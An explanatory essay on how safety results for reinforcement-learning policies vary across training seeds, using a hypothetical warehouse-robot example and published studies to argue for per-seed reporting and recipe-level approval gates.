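A rare bad seed shows up in the spread between runs. On the navigation task Goal1, BCPPO's five policies had an average CVaR of 0.173 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.361. Costs cannot be negative, so five values can have a standard deviation twice their mean only if one of them makes up most of the total. The worst policy must have had a CVaR of about 0.82, while the other four averaged about 0.01. The published mean is therefore far from the result of any of the five policies.

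One bad run can also change how methods compare. Another method, CPPO, had an average CVaR of 0.053 on the same task, so BCPPO looks three times worse. Without its worst run, BCPPO would look better than CPPO's average. A user who intends to retrain should still count that run, since the next one may turn out the same way.

Hou and colleagues checked how much of their ranking could be due to the choice of seeds. In 13 of 30 comparisons, BCPPO's average return and CVaR were both at least as good as the other method's, and one of them was better. When they resampled the five training seeds to get 95% intervals, only three comparisons favoured BCPPO on both measures.

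### Is the spread more than luck?

Even identical policies give different test results. If every policy from a recipe has a true unsafe probability of 4%, the number of unsafe episodes in a test of 200 has a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) = 2.8.

Counts of 6 and 10 are therefore quite ordinary for the same policy tested twice. A standard check compares the observed spread with this binomial noise. If kᵢ is the number of unsafe episodes for policy i, k̄ is the average count and p̄ is the pooled rate, the statistic is

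X² = Σ (kᵢ − k̄)² / [n p̄(1 − p̄)].

For five equally safe policies, X² exceeds 9.5 only about 5% of the time. Recipe A has an X² of 1.3, so the differences among A1 to A5 could be chance, and the operator has no good evidence that A1 is safer than A5. Recipe B has an X² of 110, and B5 is clearly more dangerous than the other B policies.

The policies can differ in safety even when X² is low. If a recipe's true rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the check would detect this only about one time in five with 200 episodes per policy, and about three times in five with 1,000.

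Differences between seeds also make the pooled rate less precise than the number of episodes suggests. If the true rates have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, the variance of the pooled rate is roughly

σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn),

where m is the number of policies, n the number of episodes for each, and p the average unsafe probability. Running more episodes reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. Only more training runs reduce both.

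The driving study by Tetteh and Fleming indicates the size of this effect. They added scores from a pretrained image-and-language model to a standard training method. On the hardest setting, the share of episodes that exceeded four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. Each figure comes from ten training seeds with 50 episodes each. If all 500 episodes were independent, a 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 7 to 18 percentage points. Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole training seeds instead and got an interval from 3 to 22 points. Their 500 episodes per method therefore gave only about as much precision as 170 independent ones.

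When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training with the same configuration, the rates on the four seeds that both sets shared differed by 11.5 points, almost as much as the improvement of 12.2 points. They conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but cannot estimate its size precisely.

The warehouse operator's pooled gate has the same weakness. Suppose one in five policies from recipe B has an unsafe probability of 17% and the rest average 0.75%. Leaving aside noise in the tests, a new set of five seeds has:

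- a 33% chance of containing no bad policy, for a pooled rate of 0.75%;
- a 41% chance of containing one, for a pooled rate of 4.0%;
- a 26% chance of containing two or more, for a pooled rate of at least 7.25%.

The gate would pass the recipe about three times in four, and the result would depend mostly on which seeds the operator used.

### A risky recipe with the best policies

Recipe B looks more dangerous to retrain, yet it produced B4, which had the best return of the policies the operator could install with adequate evidence of safety even after the correction for ten candidates.

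The evidence for B4 comes from its own 200 episodes, so B5's contacts with people matter only if the operator runs recipe B again.

Suppose the operator has forty warehouses and trains a separate policy for each, and both recipes behave as they did in the sample. If nobody tests the new policies, recipe A gives every warehouse a policy with an unsafe probability of about 4%. Recipe B gives about 32 warehouses policies below about 1% and the other eight policies at 17%. Both recipes cause about the same total number of unsafe episodes, but with B the people in eight warehouses face more than three times the permitted risk.

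The ranking reverses if every new policy must pass a test of 200 episodes with at most 4 unsafe ones. Recipe B's bad policies almost never pass and its good ones nearly always do, so the operator needs about 1.3 training runs per warehouse, and the installed policies have an unsafe-episode rate of around 1% or less. A policy from recipe A with a true rate of 4% passes only about one time in ten, so the operator would need about ten training runs per warehouse, and the installed policies would still have a rate of 4%.

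Recipe B is therefore the safer choice if the policies are tested, but the worse choice otherwise. Recipe A still has the higher return, about 100 compared with 91 for B's four good policies, which might justify the longer tests needed to approve A's policies.

### Always safe or never safe

Some published numbers are more extreme than the invented ones. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained eight methods with ten seeds each on two simulated tasks. In one, a quadrotor drone follows a vertical loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling, and an episode is unsafe if the drone crosses the ceiling at any of the 106 steps. In the other, a vehicle must stay in its lane for 20 seconds while following a path that leaves the lane. For each seed, they selected one checkpoint using ten episodes and then tested it on 1,000.

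| Task | Method | Safe episodes, pooled | Interquartile mean over seeds | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | CPO | 70.0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Quadrotor | SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Quadrotor | SAC with a large penalty | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Lane keeping | SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Lane keeping | CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Lane keeping | Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96.8% |

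The results for CPO on the quadrotor match seven policies that were safe in every test episode and three that were unsafe in every one. That split gives a pooled safety rate of exactly 70%, which could be mistaken for policies that each fail in about 30% of episodes. The interquartile mean drops the two highest and two lowest policies, leaving five safe policies and one unsafe one, or 83.3%. The published confidence interval, from 33.3% to 100%, fits the same split. If only two of the ten policies had failed in every episode and the rest had stayed safe, the interquartile mean would have been 100%.

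The SAC-Lagrangian results on lane keeping match the opposite split, in which three policies are always safe and seven are never safe. The interquartile mean is lower than the pooled rate in this case because it drops two of the three safe policies.

By contrast, policies trained with different seeds were similarly safe under model predictive shielding, which switches to a recovery policy when the proposed action looks unsafe. The worst policy was safe in 96.8% of lane-keeping episodes, close to the pooled rate of 97.8%. Every policy failed in a small fraction of episodes, so retraining with another seed would do little to remove these failures.

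Per-seed results should include return, or some other measure of whether the policy does the task, because safety alone is not enough to choose a policy. Seven of CPO's quadrotor policies were safe. With 1,000 safe episodes, any one of them has an unsafe probability of at most 0.5%, even after correcting for a choice among ten. But CPO's typical position error was 10.6 metres on a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres. Only the ceiling counted as unsafe, so these policies may have been safe because they flew nowhere near the loop.

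#### Making safety independent of the seed

PS2-RL, the method Yun and colleagues propose, was safe in every test episode for every seed on both tasks. It trains a backup policy that brings the drone back to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. A final layer on the task policy then replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy return the drone safely.

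The guarantee holds for any task policy, even a badly trained one, so it does not depend on the training seed. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from their best-tracking quadrotor policy, the policy crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes because it had learned to rely on the layer.

Where it applies, this approach is better than any gate because it prevents the seed tail rather than trying to detect it. It requires an exact model of how the system moves, with no randomness, and a starting state from which the backup policy can return safely. A drone under a fixed ceiling can nearly meet these conditions, but a warehouse with unpredictable people and forklift drivers does not. The seed can still affect how well the policy does its task. Across PS2-RL's ten seeds, the quadrotor's position error averaged 0.61 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

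### How little a few seeds prove

Most studies use three to ten training seeds. The bound for test episodes also applies to seeds, with each training run as one trial. Let f be the chance that a new run of the recipe produces a policy that fails the gate. If m independent runs all pass, then with 95% confidence

f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

| Training seeds, all passing | Upper bound on the share that fail | Chance of seeing no failure if one in five fails |
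|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% |
| 59 | 5% | Under 0.01% |

All five policies from recipe A had observed rates of at most 5%, but this is still consistent with up to 45% of A's future policies failing the same gate. For recipe B, with one failure in five, the upper bound is 66%. The operator therefore cannot conclude from these ten policies that B produces failures more often than A. The operator does know that B can produce a policy with a rate of about 17%, and that none of A's five policies had a comparable rate.

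Testing the same five policies for longer does not change these bounds.

*CRAX* measured how the precision of average results improves with more seeds. Averaged over the methods and over both reward and cost, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

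On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 varied more. This is likely when a recipe fails occasionally. If one run in ten fails, three seeds contain no failure 73% of the time, and the interval then reflects only the differences among successful runs. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is consistent. The interval also describes the average across seeds, so it can be narrow even if one policy in ten is dangerous.

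*CRAX* supports its warning about seeds by citing *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) by Agarwal and colleagues, and it uses ten seeds in its main experiments. Its summary table then combines the results from ten policies, with 128 test episodes each, and labels a method safe on a task if the average cost is below 25. The table is a reasonable overview of a large benchmark, but it doesn't show how often retraining would produce an unsafe policy.

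### Gates that keep the policies apart

The better gate depends on whether the operator is approving a single policy or a training recipe. For a policy that will stay unchanged, it is enough to check that the upper bound on its unsafe probability is within the budget. For a recipe, the operator can require every policy to pass this check, but then a recipe can fail for lack of evidence. After 200 episodes each, none of A's policies has an upper bound within the 5% budget, although all of their true unsafe probabilities may be within it.

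A quantile over seeds is more suitable for a recipe that will run again without full testing. The operator might require 95% confidence that at least 90% of new policies would pass the gate. This takes 29 training runs with no failures, or 46 runs if one may fail. Requiring only 80% of new policies to pass, at the same confidence, reduces these numbers to 14 and 22. If training is expensive, testing each new policy before installing it will often cost less than training 29 policies to show that testing is unnecessary.

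The share of seeds that pass does not show how badly the others failed. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the one Walker2d policy that failed the CVaR test exceeded the budget of 25 by only 3.3, whereas three of CPO's quadrotor policies seem to have crossed the ceiling every time. To account for this difference, the operator could add a severity limit, such as rejecting any recipe that has produced a policy with an observed unsafe probability above 10%, which rules out B and keeps A. Because this limit uses only the policies already trained, it should accompany a quantile, not replace it.

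#### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, replace the single threshold with a comparison between two distributions. They developed the method to control training, and it works as follows:

1. Divide each episode's cost by the budget and cap the result at 1. Every episode at or over budget then has a value of exactly 1.
2. Describe acceptable behaviour with a reference distribution. This sets a share of episodes with no cost, a share at or over budget, and a smooth curve for the episodes in between.
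3. Measure how far the policy's costs are from the reference, using a quantity called the kernelized Stein discrepancy. It needs only a sample of costs and a formula for the reference.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the policy's risk. In its basic form this is the risk under the reference plus a constant times the discrepancy, where "risk" is an average that can give expensive episodes extra weight.
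5. If the bound is within the limit, train for more reward. If not, ignore reward and train only to reduce cost.

Chemingui and colleagues report that this led to fewer and less severe violations during training than the comparison methods did, with competitive returns.

When used as a gate, the comparison can detect changes that a count of violations misses. If most episodes start using 90% of the budget, the count stays at zero even though the distribution has clearly moved. But the result depends heavily on the reference, which the designer has to choose. Chemingui and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats any mismatch with the reference as unsafe behaviour, even when the reference is unrealistic for the task.

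The method is less suited to finding rare disasters. With a budget of 25, the cap gives an episode with a cost of 26 the same value as one with a cost of 500. The basic discrepancy is also an average over all pairs of episodes. If one episode in 100 is disastrous, it appears in only 199 of the 10,000 pairs and raises the share of episodes over budget by one percentage point, so it will usually change the result only slightly. A reference that allows 1% of episodes over budget would accept it.

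The comparison also has to run separately for each policy. If the operator pooled the episodes from all five seeds, recipes A and B would have the same distribution of safe and unsafe episodes, and SteinGate could not distinguish them.

### Three objections to looking at the worst seed

A gate based on the worst result penalises researchers who train more policies, because that result can only stay the same or get worse as seeds are added. This gives them a reason to stop at three seeds. Suppose every policy from a recipe has a true unsafe probability of 4%, within the 5% budget, and is tested on 200 episodes. The chance that at least one observed rate exceeds 5% is about 63% with five seeds and 98% with twenty.

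The worst result across seeds is a poor basis for a gate unless the number of seeds is fixed in advance and is the same for every recipe. An upper bound on the share of failing policies works better because it tightens as more seeds pass. The worst result still belongs in the report because the share of failures doesn't show how bad a known failure was.

A bad policy such as B5 does no harm if the operator tests it and throws it away. This protection fails if the operator later skips the test to save time, or if the test leaves out the situation in which the policy fails. Discarding B5 also does not protect most readers of research papers. They usually receive the recipe and not the tested policies, so they will train with their own seeds and may get a policy as bad as B5.

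The strongest practical argument for keeping a pass-fail gate is accountability. Somebody has to approve or reject a policy, and a table of forty numbers gives that person plenty of room to argue for the answer they want. A fixed rule leaves less room for that. The operator can set the rule before the test, apply it strictly, and still file the full results for every policy.

The rule should also state exactly what is being approved. The warehouse operator has good grounds to approve installing B4 unchanged but refuse a request to retrain with recipe B and install the result untested, so a single verdict on recipe B is not enough.

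### The table to ask for

To judge a training recipe, a reader should ask for a table with one row per trained policy, which for the warehouse would look like this. The values in the contact column are averages over the worst 20 of the 200 episodes, assuming four seconds of contact in every unsafe episode.

| Policy | Unsafe episodes (of 200) | Observed unsafe probability | 95% upper bound | Contact in the worst 10% of episodes | Return | Bound within 5%? |
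|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 3.0% | 5.8% | 1.2 s | 96 | No |
| A2 | 7 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.4 s | 98 | No |
| A3 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 1.6 s | 100 | No |
| A4 | 9 | 4.5% | 7.7% | 1.8 s | 102 | No |
| A5 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 2.0 s | 104 | No |
| B1 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.2 s | 88 | Yes |
| B2 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.2 s | 90 | Yes |
| B3 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.4 s | 92 | Yes |
| B4 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 0.4 s | 94 | Yes |
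| B5 | 34 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 4.0 s | 116 | No |

Each upper bound assumes that its policy is the only candidate, so a reader who picks a policy from the table still has to correct for selecting among several. The caption should give the unsafe event, the horizon, the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and whether the policies sampled their actions or used the mean action.

It should also state how many training runs were started, including any that crashed or were left out. Five good policies from five runs and five from eight would fill the same rows, but the second training recipe may fail more than a third of the time. If there is no room for the full table, the most useful figures to keep are the number of runs started, the number that passed and the worst run's result.
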